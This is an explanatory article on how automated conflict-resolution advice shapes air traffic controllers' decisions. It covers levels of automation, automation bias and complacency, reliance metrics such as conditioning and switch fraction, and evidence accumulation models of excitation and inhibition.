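# Human control and automated advice in air traffic control: when a system's suggestion becomes the controller's decision

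## What does a controller decide, and which parts can a system take over?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them along their routes in an orderly way. Licensed controllers watch the traffic on radar displays and give pilots instructions, which pilots have to follow. Computers have long helped by tracking aircraft, predicting their paths and warning of problems. Some systems also propose solutions, which the controller can refuse. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades studying how free controllers are in practice to refuse a solution once it is on the screen.

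En-route controllers handle aircraft that are cruising, or climbing or descending at high altitude. Each team is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. At Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which handles flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, each team has two people. The executive controller talks to the pilots, while the coordinating controller deals with neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic before it enters their own (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2022).

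Controllers must keep two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may pass directly over another as long as the vertical gap holds. A conflict is a predicted loss of both separations at once. Good controllers aim for more than the minimum. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through a version of the basic course that the British provider NATS gives its trainees. The course teaches a fail-safe technique, in which the aircraft should stay apart even if the controller never speaks to them again. By this standard, an instruction that works only if a second one follows in time is a poor one, even though the distances on the display may look fine when the controller gives it.

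Keeping aircraft apart is a different job from traffic flow management, which happens hours or minutes earlier and concerns how many flights enter an area. A flow manager who expects more flights in a sector at noon than its controllers can handle may hold some on the ground or reroute them. No two aircraft are converging yet, so there is usually time to compare plans. A controller with two converging jets has a few minutes to separate them. Findings about advice in one job may therefore not apply to the other.

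### One conflict from start to finish

Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues gave thirteen Swedish controllers a conflict of the kind that trainees encounter first (*Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*). A Boeing 737 and a Boeing 777 cruise at flight level 360, roughly 36,000 feet, on tracks that cross at a right angle. A second 777 crosses the sector 1,000 feet below them, and an Airbus A320 crosses 1,000 feet above. If the controller does nothing, the first two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other after about 5 minutes 34 seconds and reach the same point at 5 minutes 59 seconds.

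Those 25 seconds are a thin margin. At the speeds on their labels, 453 and 486 knots, the two jets close at √(453² + 486²), or about 664 knots. That is about eleven miles a minute, so a 5-mile gap closes in less than half a minute. The controller has to resolve the conflict well before the jets are that close.

After the exercise, the controllers watched a recording of their own eye movements and explained what they had been doing. Meyer and colleagues sorted the explanations by the four steps of a "conflict life cycle": detection, planning (which they call solution probing), implementation and monitoring.

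Controllers detect conflicts largely by ruling out pairs of aircraft. De Rooij and colleagues found that controllers at Maastricht compare flight levels first, then directions, and turn to speeds only when both look doubtful, because speed takes the most effort to work with. Here the flight levels rule out the A320 and the lower 777, which leaves the crossing pair. Software can do this detection. Maastricht's near-term alert puts an orange diamond in the labels of two aircraft when it predicts a loss of separation within six minutes, and at that setting it would mark this pair from the start.

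When planning a solution, the controller can change an aircraft's level, heading or speed. The experimenters placed the other two aircraft to block the obvious solution, which is to climb or descend one aircraft by 1,000 feet. A change of 2,000 feet would have to pass through an occupied level. Changing speed alone doesn't help much either, because the 737 would have to fly about 60 knots slower from the start to pass 5 miles clear of the 777, and that is a large reduction for an airliner at that height. Turning one jet behind the other works but lengthens its route. A small turn for each also works, as does a descent delayed until the lower 777 is out of the way. Several of these solutions are safe, but they differ in how much they disturb the flights and how much monitoring they need afterwards.

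The controller then picks one and gives the instruction by radio or data link. After that, the controller monitors whether the pilot is complying and whether the predicted closest distance is growing. The cycle ends when the two aircraft have passed their closest point.

Two safety nets back all this up. A short-term conflict alert makes the labels of both aircraft flash on the controller's screen. A separate system in the cockpits gives the pilots a resolution advisory, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It normally comes between 25 seconds and a minute before a potential collision, according to Flight International. In this exercise that means between 4:59 and 5:34. Researchers also use "resolution advisory" for a manoeuvre that a system proposes to a *controller* to remove a conflict. That kind can come minutes earlier, so the controller has time to think about it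 and turn it down.

Sources disagree about which step is hardest. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an article in an online library of aviation safety, calls detection arguably the most complex part of the job and treats resolution as fairly straightforward once the controller has found the conflict. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that planning is harder. Their controllers named the most cues for that step, and individuals varied greatly in which cues they used. However, the number of cues is only a rough measure of difficulty, and an exercise with a single conflict makes detection easy.

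Both may be right, depending on the conflict. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) trained 24 students for an hour and then tracked their eyes in busier simulated traffic. Only eight solved a simple conflict between two aircraft. The sixteen who failed had looked at the pair for 16 seconds on average, against 36 for those who succeeded, and fifteen of the sixteen gave neither aircraft an instruction. In a harder conflict among three aircraft, roughly half failed. These students had looked at the aircraft for at least as long as the successful ones but gave about a third as many instructions. They had apparently seen the problem but not worked out how to solve it. Navia and colleagues suggest an alert when a controller hasn't noticed a conflict, and recommended solutions when the controller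 has noticed it but can't resolve it. Professionals would probably do far better than a third on the simple conflict, so the failure rates mean little for a real control room and the two kinds of failure are more informative.

### Stages and levels

*Flight to the Future*, a 1997 report by the US National Research Council, defines automation as any device or system that takes over, wholly or partly, a function that a person used to perform. In a 2000 paper that most later work builds on, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split such functions into four stages that a machine can take over separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A radar tracker that attaches a callsign and a level to each blip works at the first stage, and a tool that computes how close the 737 and the 777 will come works at the second. A system that picks a turn for the 737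 works at the third, and a data link that sends the turn to the cockpit works at the fourth.

A control centre can automate the first two stages heavily without automating the third. Carvell and colleagues describe present operations this way, with tools that flag conflicts and predict paths but suggest no action. However, an undated SKYbrary article on keeping controllers in the loop describes tools that propose solutions as beginning to appear.

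Within the decision stage there is the further matter of how much say the machine has. The usual scale for this began under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. They proposed levels of automation, as Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recalls, to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or it was not. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applied a ten-level version to the choice of decisions and actions:

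| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Offers a short list |
| 4 | Proposes one option |
| 5 | Proposes one and carries it out once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
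| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person |

The degree of automation rises as a system takes on the later of the four stages, and as it gains authority at any one stage.

The scale is useful for describing who does what, but it has limits. Sheridan never meant it as a design guide. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Two products at level 4 can also differ a great deal in when the proposal appears and how much of the reasoning the controller can see.

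The National Research Council attached one practical rule to its version of the scale. The more uncertain or risky an action's outcome, the lower its level of automation should be. Handing an aircraft to the next controller is predictable, so a machine can do it with little harm. Sending an instruction to a pilot is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or follow it incorrectly. By that rule, the turn for the 737 should have a fairly low level of automation.

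### Five versions of the same conflict

Suppose the 737 and the 777 are back on their tracks, and only the system changes.

In the first version, the system highlights the labels of the two aircraft, and the controller has to find and choose a manoeuvre unaided. The National Research Council counts this as filtering, a form of information automation, so it does not appear on the ten-level scale. The tool may still affect the controller's attention. Meyer and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Lundberg and colleagues that pointed to a possible trade-off between scanning the traffic oneself and using a detection tool.

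In the second version, the system lists three solutions and the controller picks one: turn the 737 behind the 777, turn the 777 behind the 737, or take the 737 down to level 340 once the lower 777 has gone by. This is level 2 or 3, depending on how complete the list is. The list leaves out a small turn for each aircraft, so a controller who would have preferred that has to think of it after being shown three acceptable answers.

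A third design proposes one solution, such as a 20-degree turn for the 737. At level 4, the controller may still have to speak the instruction to the pilot. At level 5, a single click approves the turn and sends it, an arrangement de Rooij and colleagues call management by consent.

The fourth acts unless vetoed, which they call management by exception. The same turn appears with a countdown of perhaps thirty seconds, and the instruction goes out when it ends. A controller may do nothing because they have studied the turn and like it, or because they are busy with another aircraft and have not looked.

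In the last version, the system acts alone. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* describes a design in which controllers can hand conflicts to the system, but the system may also send a resolution straight to the aircraft, without the controller's approval, if the time left before loss of separation falls below a threshold. If the threshold were two minutes, for example, the system would send its message to the 737 at 3:34. The controller could then only watch the result or try to reverse it.

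### Why the middle versions are the difficult ones

To judge a proposed turn, a controller needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting how they will develop. Here, the controller reads "360" on two labels, understands that the two aircraft's paths cross and that other traffic occupies the levels directly above and below, and projects that the two would meet just before the six-minute mark and where the 737 would be if it turned.

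A controller without advice has to build most of this while working out a solution. When a system proposes a turn, the controller can approve it without having built any of this. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop work, alongside passive monitoring. Yet researchers have also looked to intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and aware, which is the idea behind *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Experiments are needed to show whether a given design does this, because its level on the automation scale is not enough to tell.

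A system can also influence the choice of what to do. The controller plainly makes that choice when the system only highlights the pair, and does not when the system acts alone. In between, the controller chooses from a set of options that the system has put together. For example, a controller who would have turned the 777 unaided might look over the system's proposal to turn the 737 and accept it, and the aircraft pass 7 miles apart. Nobody has made a mistake, but the 737 has flown a detour because of the proposal. This difference between the advised choice and the unaided one is called *conditioning*. It can help, as it would have helped the students who saw the three-aircraft conflict and then did too little, or it can do harm, if the proposal rests on a wrong forecast and the controller would have known better, and the log would show an approval in either case.

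Such differences are probably common. Although Meyer's thirteen controllers averaged nearly seventeen years of experience and faced a beginner-level conflict, they differed widely in their timing and in the solutions they chose. Any single proposal will therefore differ from what some of them would have done. Meyer and colleagues also draw on the view, from research into expert decisions, that experts seldom weigh several options and usually act on the first credible one that comes to mind. A proposal displayed before the controller has thought of a solution has a good chance of becoming that option.

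## How can one tell that a suggestion has shaped the choice?

One cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a system's suggestions have shaped controllers' choices. If controllers accept 85% of the manoeuvres a new system proposes, the system may have taken over most of the decisions, or it may be proposing what the controllers were about to do anyway.

Much of the agreement between people and an automated system would occur without the system's advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online whether two photographs showed the same person, and had an AI system judge the same pairs. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants answered before they saw any advice. Their answers already matched 89% of the AI's correct verdicts and 26% of its wrong ones, or about 85% overall. Such agreement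 should be lower in air traffic control, where a conflict has more than two possible answers, but the acceptance rate does not show how much of it there is.

### Comparing with the unaided choice

The missing number is what the controllers would have done without the proposal. Conditioning is the difference:

conditioning = P(choose A, given advice A) − P(choose A, no advice)

In an example with invented numbers, 100 controllers are given the earlier conflict between the 737 and the 777 without advice, and 40 of them turn the 737. Another 100 are given the same conflict with a proposal to turn the 737, and 70 do so. Conditioning is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. If 70 of the first group had also turned the 737, the acceptance rate would still be 70%, but conditioning would be zero.

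This is a net figure. The proposal might have persuaded 35 controllers to turn the 737 and dissuaded 5 who would otherwise have turned it. Measuring the difference also takes many controllers. Meyer and colleagues tested thirteen in all. Even with thirteen in each group, the 95% margin of error on that 30-point difference would be about 36 points either way, so the experiment could not rule out that the proposal had no effect.

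In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024) measured how much seeing a suggestion changed people's choices, which they call the "reveal effect". Their 153 participants chose between cards that paid out with different probabilities. A computerised "teacher" picked a card each time, but the screen showed its pick on only 60% of trials. Participants chose the teacher's card 66% of the time when they could see the pick and 48% when they could not. Part of this difference came from a constant preference for the advised card, whatever the teacher's record. A control centre could use the same method by having its system compute proposals for some conflicts without displaying them.

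Most researchers instead ask for an answer, show the advice and let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It gives every participant a personal baseline and allows a further measure, the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. In the invented case, 60 controllers would have done something other than turn the 737. If 30 of them changed their minds and nobody else did, the switch fraction is 50%, agreement is 70% and conditioning is 30 points. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so a report that "controllers relied on the system half the time" means little unless it states whether that is half of all decisions or half of the initial disagreements.

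The switch fraction leaves out cases where the person and the system agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them because nobody can infer reliance from them. That is reasonable for measuring the choice itself, but a controller who sees their own idea confirmed may stop looking for a better one or monitor the result less closely, and the switch fraction would miss that.

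Asking people for an answer before they see the advice can also change how much the advice influences them. When Kokje and colleagues showed the AI's verdict together with the photographs, participants agreed with about 28% of its wrong verdicts, hardly more than the 26% they agreed with by chance when they answered unaided. When participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, they finally agreed with about 38% of the wrong ones. These figures are rough because each participant saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, but they are a reason to test controllers with the advice timed as it would be at work.

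### Bias and complacency

Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the available evidence warrants, so unlike conditioning, it is a fault by definition. Suppose the system proposes climbing the 737 by 1,000 feet, to the level where the A320 is crossing. A controller who can see the A320's level on its label but approves the climb anyway has given the proposal too much weight.

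Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Controllers work under these conditions for much of a shift, such as when a pilot calls while a proposal is on the screen.

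Either fault can lead to two kinds of error. Approving the climb into the A320's level is an error of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice. An error of omission happens when the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it. For example, the software might fail to mark the 737 and the 777 with its orange diamonds, and a controller who relies on the diamonds might not compare the two aircraft.

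An error does not prove either fault, though. A controller who checks sensibly will still miss the occasional failure, and a complacent one can go years without an error if the system happens not to fail. Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking is enough. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* refers to models in which people seek out information based on its expected value and the effort needed to get it. If a system fails once in ten thousand proposals and each check takes attention away from other aircraft, the right amount of checking may be fairly low.

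### What each measure picks up

Overrides can mislead as evidence, although an override, unlike an acceptance, at least shows that somebody disagreed. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials and participants overrode it on 30.5%. Two out of three of those overrides were mistakes. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. They responded appropriately on about 64% of trials, whereas accepting all the advice would have got them to 75%. Adding explanations and more detailed advice raised the rate of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants got no better at spotting bad advice. The rate rose because they accepted more advice of every kind, and most of it was correct.

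In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate two kinds of loss in how people use AI advice. They compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often, but always in the cases where following helps most. The difference in their performance is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. The ideal decision-maker still loses something by following too often or too seldom, and this is the *reliance loss*. Telling people how accurate the system is may correct a reliance loss, while a discrimination loss calls for a better display or a stronger reason to think each case through.

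Two simpler rates provide some of the same information. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. For the participants in Kokje and colleagues' study who answered first, these rates work out to about 59% and 84%. They resisted wrong advice fairly well but rejected a good deal of correct advice, which an overall switching rate of 44% would not show.

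All of this needs a right answer to score against, and air traffic problems often have several. A researcher can plant a proposal that is plainly wrong, such as the climb into the A320's level, but can't mark most ordinary proposals right or wrong. The main advantage of conditioning here is that it needs no right answer, but it does need a rule for what counts as the same choice, such as whether a controller who gives a 20-degree turn has accepted a proposed 30-degree turn. For quantities like headings, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a continuous measure of how far people shift their answer towards the advice. A controller who had planned 10 degrees and settles on 20 has moved halfway to the proposed 30, so the weight is 0.5.

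Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a controller who approves a turn in two seconds may have skipped the check or may have worked out the same turn before the suggestion appeared. Response times are more useful when researchers model them together with the choices. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes this approach for decision aids, including those that warn of conflicts.

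A record of whether people check the information behind a recommendation comes closer to measuring complacency. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants saw the AI's verdict and could press a key to see the similarity score it was based on. They did so for 12% of correct verdicts and 20% of wrong ones. But when the verdict was correct, those who asked for the score did worse than those who didn't, probably because they already had doubts and the score didn't settle them. Checking is therefore evidence that someone doubts a recommendation, but the doubt may be misplaced. Checks are also recorded only when the information takes a click to see. Flight levels are always on the labels, so a controller can check them without leaving a record.

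Eye tracking can supply some of that missing evidence. A controller who approves the climb without looking at the A320 can't have checked its level just then, though they may have remembered it. Looking is weaker evidence of understanding, since many students in Navia and colleagues' study looked at the three aircraft and still failed to separate them.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for any of these. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it, and found them quite low on average. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, show how the two can diverge. Their participants judged whether a pattern was more blue or more orange, with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one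 group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but switching to the aid's answer rose slightly in one group and fell slightly in the other. Only the difference between these two trends was statistically clear.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Even a perfect measure of influence would leave open whether the influence is worth having. That depends partly on how often the advice is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that correct advice raises a controller's accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. Wrong advice costs so much more because people who are good at the job unaided have little room to improve and a long way to fall. If the system is right in a share *r* of cases, the net effect in points is

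5*r* − 40(1 − *r*) = 45*r* − 40

The net change in accuracy is zero when the aid's reliability, *r*, is 40/45, or about 89%. At 95% reliability, the aid adds 4.75 points and subtracts 2, so accuracy rises by 2.75 points. At 75%, it adds 3.75 and subtracts 10, so accuracy falls by 6.25 points.

This imbalance is realistic. In an experiment reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an aid did modestly better than people without one when the aid was right, but on six events that it got wrong they were correct 65% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. The accuracy at which automation starts to help varies a great deal. In *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) pooled earlier research and estimated this threshold at about 65% correct, with a broad confidence interval. A threshold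 of 65% implies that wrong advice does a little under twice as much harm as correct advice does good, compared with eight times as much in the invented case.

A probe's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict probe in the American en-route system was more than 65% accurate if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, but fell short of 65% if they did not. Suppose a probe examines 1,000 pairs, 12 of which are in real conflict. If it flags 10 of those 12 and 10 pairs that are not in conflict, it is right about 988 pairs, or 98.8%, but half of the alerts are false, and the controller mostly experiences the alerts.

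The bigger weakness in the calculation is that it treats the 5-point gain from correct advice and the 40-point loss from wrong advice as fixed. People give a less reliable aid less weight, so both numbers should shrink as reliability falls. If controllers followed the advice half as readily at 75% reliability, the effects would drop to 2.5 and 20, and the net loss would be about 3.1 points instead of 6.25. There would still be a loss because halving both numbers leaves the break-even point at 89% reliability. General wariness therefore reduces the harm, but to benefit from the 75% aid, controllers would have to reject wrong advice more than they reject correct advice. If they kept 4 of the 5 points and cut the 40 to 10, the aid would produce a net gain of half a point.

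People also misjudge how much to rely on advice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that people may keep relying on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* notes that people also often underweight valuable advice. Timing may explain some of both errors. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, drew on experiments in which participants re-estimated an aid's reliability after every case. The estimates lagged behind the true figure and depended heavily on the last few cases. A controller who has just seen two bad proposals may therefore discount a system that is right 95% of the time, and lose some of the 2.75 points it could have added.

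## What does advice do inside a single decision?

People could use an aid's advice in two ways. They might consider it alongside what the display shows, or it might trigger their answer more or less by itself. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, tried to distinguish these in a task where people judged whether aircraft were in conflict. Participants worked without help in a manual condition, while in the others an aid recommended an answer and was right either 75% or 95% of the time.

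Compared with the manual condition, participants were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than in matching cases in the manual condition. The 75% aid affected choices and response times less than the 95% aid did, and participants trusted it less.

Either form of influence would make people agree with an aid more often. To tell the two apart, the researchers used a model of how a decision develops from moment to moment, which they had built with two other researchers for an earlier experiment.

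### Twelve hundred decisions with an aid

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested 24 psychology students and members of the public for that experiment, reported in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021). A simulated radar display showed two aircraft at 37,000 feet, flying at right angles to each other towards the same point. The situation was much like the conflict between the 737 and the 777, but without the other traffic. Participants had eight seconds to press one key for "conflict" or another for "no conflict". In the aided blocks, a recommendation appeared under each aircraft's label. In the manual blocks, a meaningless row of hash signs appeared there instead.

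Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with the aid. The aid was right 90% of the time, about as often as the researchers expected people to be right on their own. To discourage copying, the researchers used a cash bonus formula that took off nine points for accepting wrong advice but only one for rejecting correct advice. Someone who copied the aid through a block of 600 decisions would have gained 540 points and lost 540, earning no bonus. Participants didn't know the exact weights, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice would reduce their bonus much more than rejecting correct advice.

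| Advice | Correct answers, with aid | Correct answers, manual | Time for a correct answer, with aid | Time for a correct answer, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The manual figures come from matching pairs of aircraft, so the differences between the columns show the effect of the advice. Right advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. But right advice had the larger effect relative to the number of answers it could change. Unaided participants got only 11% of the pairs wrong, and right advice removed nearly half of those errors, while wrong advice made about 18% of otherwise correct answers wrong.

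By these figures, participants with the aid were correct about 92% of the time overall. That is slightly better than both their score alone and the 90% they would have scored by copying the aid.

The participants who gained the most from right advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79). This suggests that people differed mainly in how much weight they gave the aid, and much less in how well they told good advice from bad.

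### A race between two answers

Strickland and colleagues used an *evidence accumulation model*, which treats a decision as a race between the possible answers. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews the use of such models in studies of air traffic control, driving and medical diagnosis.

Each possible answer, "conflict" or "no conflict", has an accumulator, which is a running total of the evidence for it. Once the aircraft appear, both totals grow, each at a rate that depends on how clearly the display supports that answer and how much attention the person is paying. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. A cautious person has a high threshold, which takes longer to reach but makes errors less likely. The measured response time also includes the time it takes to see the display and press the key.

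Advice can change the rates in two ways. *Excitation* speeds up the answer that the advice favours, and *inhibition* slows down the answer that it opposes. If V is an answer's rate without advice, the rates with advice are:

favoured answer: V + E

opposed answer: V − I

This example uses invented numbers and no random variation. Both totals start at zero, and the threshold is 2. The two aircraft are in conflict. The person's evidence for "conflict" grows by 2 per second and the evidence for "no conflict" by 1. "Conflict" reaches the threshold after 2/2 = 1 second, while "no conflict" would have needed 2 seconds, so the person correctly answers "conflict".

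If the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict" and the advice works only through inhibition (I = 0.4, E = 0), the rate for "conflict" falls to 1.6. "Conflict" then reaches the threshold after 1.25 seconds, while "no conflict" still needs 2 seconds. The person still gives the right answer, but a quarter of a second later than without the advice.

If the same advice also has an excitation of E = 0.8, the rate for "no conflict" rises to 1.8. "No conflict" then reaches the threshold after 1.11 seconds, before "conflict" does at 1.25 seconds, so the person gives the wrong answer.

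More generally, wrong advice flips the answer when the wrong answer's new rate is higher than the right answer's new rate:

V(wrong) + E > V(right) − I

which rearranges to

E + I > V(right) − V(wrong)

To flip the answer, the total influence of the advice has to exceed the gap between the two unaided rates. The gap in the example is 1.0, so an influence of 0.4 is too small and 1.2 is large enough.

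The gap shrinks when a case is hard to judge. If the unaided rates were 1.6 and 1.3, inhibition of 0.4 alone would be enough to produce an error. This fits *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, in which an automated aid had more influence on people classifying shapes when the task was difficult. Having other work to do can also shrink the gap. Boag and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had to remember a second task while looking for conflicts accumulated evidence more slowly and made more mistakes.

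Whether the answer flips depends only on the sum of excitation (E) and inhibition (I), but excitation produces errors much faster. If a total influence of 1.2 is all excitation, the wrong answer's rate rises to 2.2 and it wins after 0.91 seconds, sooner than the person would have answered unaided. If it is all inhibition, the right answer's rate drops to 0.8, and the wrong answer, whose rate is unchanged, wins after 2 seconds. In a control room, the extra second would give the controller a chance to notice something on the display.

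The difference is greatest when someone hasn't looked at the aircraft at all, so both unaided rates are zero. Inhibition alone can't produce an answer because it only slows accumulation. An excitation of 0.8 reaches the threshold in 2.5 seconds, so the person answers on the advice alone. Strickland and colleagues define over-reliance as excitation strong enough to trigger a response without any evidence from the task.

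### Why right advice helps at all

In the example without random variation, inhibition can't improve accuracy, because the right answer wins anyway. In the full model, the rates and starting points vary from one decision to the next, and the wrong answer sometimes gets ahead by chance. Correct advice helps by slowing the wrong answer down.

To see how much this matters, let each rate vary around the same averages as before (2.0 and 1.0), following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. The right answer wins whenever its rate happens to be the higher of the two, which gives these results:

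| | No advice | I = 0.4, E = 0 | I = 0.4, E = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice is right | 88% | 95% | over 99% |
| Correct when the advice is wrong | 88% | 76% | 41% |
| Correct overall, 75% reliable aid | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Correct overall, 95% reliable aid | 88% | 94% | 97% |

The middle column is close to what the 24 participants did, with 94% correct after right advice and 73% after wrong advice. A constant push towards whatever the aid recommends is enough to produce this pattern. People can resist bad advice without a special ability to spot it, because their own evidence from the display usually outweighs it.

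The bottom two rows show that the best amount of influence depends on how reliable the aid is. With the 75% aid, the weaker influence raises accuracy by 2 points and the stronger one lowers it by 3. With the 95% aid, the stronger influence gives higher accuracy than the weaker one. Giving a reliable aid more weight therefore makes sense, even though it leads to more errors on the few occasions when the aid is wrong.

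### How reliability changes the influence

If advice works through excitation, people should respond faster than usual when they agree with it, whereas if it works through inhibition, they should respond more slowly than usual when they disagree. The 2021 results fit inhibition. Participants were no faster than in the manual blocks when they correctly agreed with the aid, but they took almost half a second longer when they correctly disagreed.

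Strickland and colleagues then fitted the model to each participant's choices and response times. Estimated excitation was only two to three standard deviations above zero, compared with about ten to thirteen for inhibition. In simulations with the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the benefit of right advice and most of the harm of wrong advice. Thresholds hardly changed, so the aid didn't make people noticeably more careless or more cautious.

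Strickland and colleagues' explanation is that inhibition lets people use advice without letting it decide for them. Participants had a reason to do this, since copying the aid earned no bonus. The researchers expected that people might use excitation more if they knew the aid was better than they were, or if accepting wrong advice had only minor consequences.

The 2023 experiment supports the first of these predictions. In *Automated decision aids*, participants treated the 75% aid mainly as an advisor. With the 95% aid, they also counted the recommendation directly as evidence for its answer, an effect called excitation. The paper describes this as giving the aid more autonomous influence over the decision. Participants may still have looked at the aircraft, because excitation adds to the evidence a person has gathered and replaces it only if it is strong enough to reach the threshold first.

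People who trusted the aids more also tended to show more of this direct influence, although trust ratings generally predict reliance poorly. Perhaps trust affects excitation in particular, and measures of overall reliance obscure the connection because they combine excitation with inhibition. The correlation doesn't establish whether trust made people use the advice more directly or whether using it that way, with good results, made them trust it.

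The tutorial *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (2026) restates the finding in terms of how reliable the aid is compared with the person using it. People rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no more reliable than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable. If this is right, the same aid could influence two controllers differently. An aid that is right 95% of the time would outperform a trainee who is right 85% of the time, but not an expert who is right 98% of the time, so the trainee would be more likely to use excitation.

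The evidence doesn't yet establish that people respond to how an aid's accuracy compares with their own. The aids in these two experiments were right 75%, 90% and 95% of the time, and people may be responding only to those percentages. A better test would keep the aid at 90% and change the difficulty of the task, so that unaided people scored 80% in one condition and 97% in another. If the comparison matters, excitation should appear mainly in the condition where unaided people score 80%.

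People also have to judge how reliable an aid is. In their 2024 paper on learning about reliability, Strickland and colleagues cite several studies in which operators were more likely to accept advice they judged more reliable. Since these judgements lag behind the aid's actual record, a person could keep counting its advice directly for a while after it has become less reliable than they are.

The tutorial also reanalyses an experiment in which participants looked for conflicts and, in some blocks, also had to press a different key for certain callsigns, whatever the two aircraft were doing. The estimate for excitation was slightly positive in the blocks without this extra task and slightly negative in the blocks with it. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, but the difference between them was fairly clear. In the blocks with the extra task, participants who answered quickly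 on the aid's advice could have missed a callsign, so they had a reason to wait.

The effect of extra work on reliance may depend on where it makes people look. This extra task required people to look at the aircraft, because the callsigns were on the aircraft labels. A phone call from the next sector would take their attention elsewhere. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the research on complacency, in which people tend to check automation less when they have other tasks.

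### Caution and head starts

Advice can also affect the threshold. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people recruited online to look at X-rays and agree or disagree with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI or other participants, and was right about two-thirds of the time in both cases.

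Participants agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice, and the supposed source made no detectable difference to how often they agreed. But they took 90 milliseconds longer when they thought the advice came from an AI. In the fitted model, this delay came from a higher threshold, while the rates stayed the same. A second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists, gave the same main results.

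Raising both thresholds in the earlier example from 2 to 2.2 has a similar effect. The right answer takes 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0, and the wrong one would take 2.2 instead of 2.0, so the person gives the same answer slightly later.

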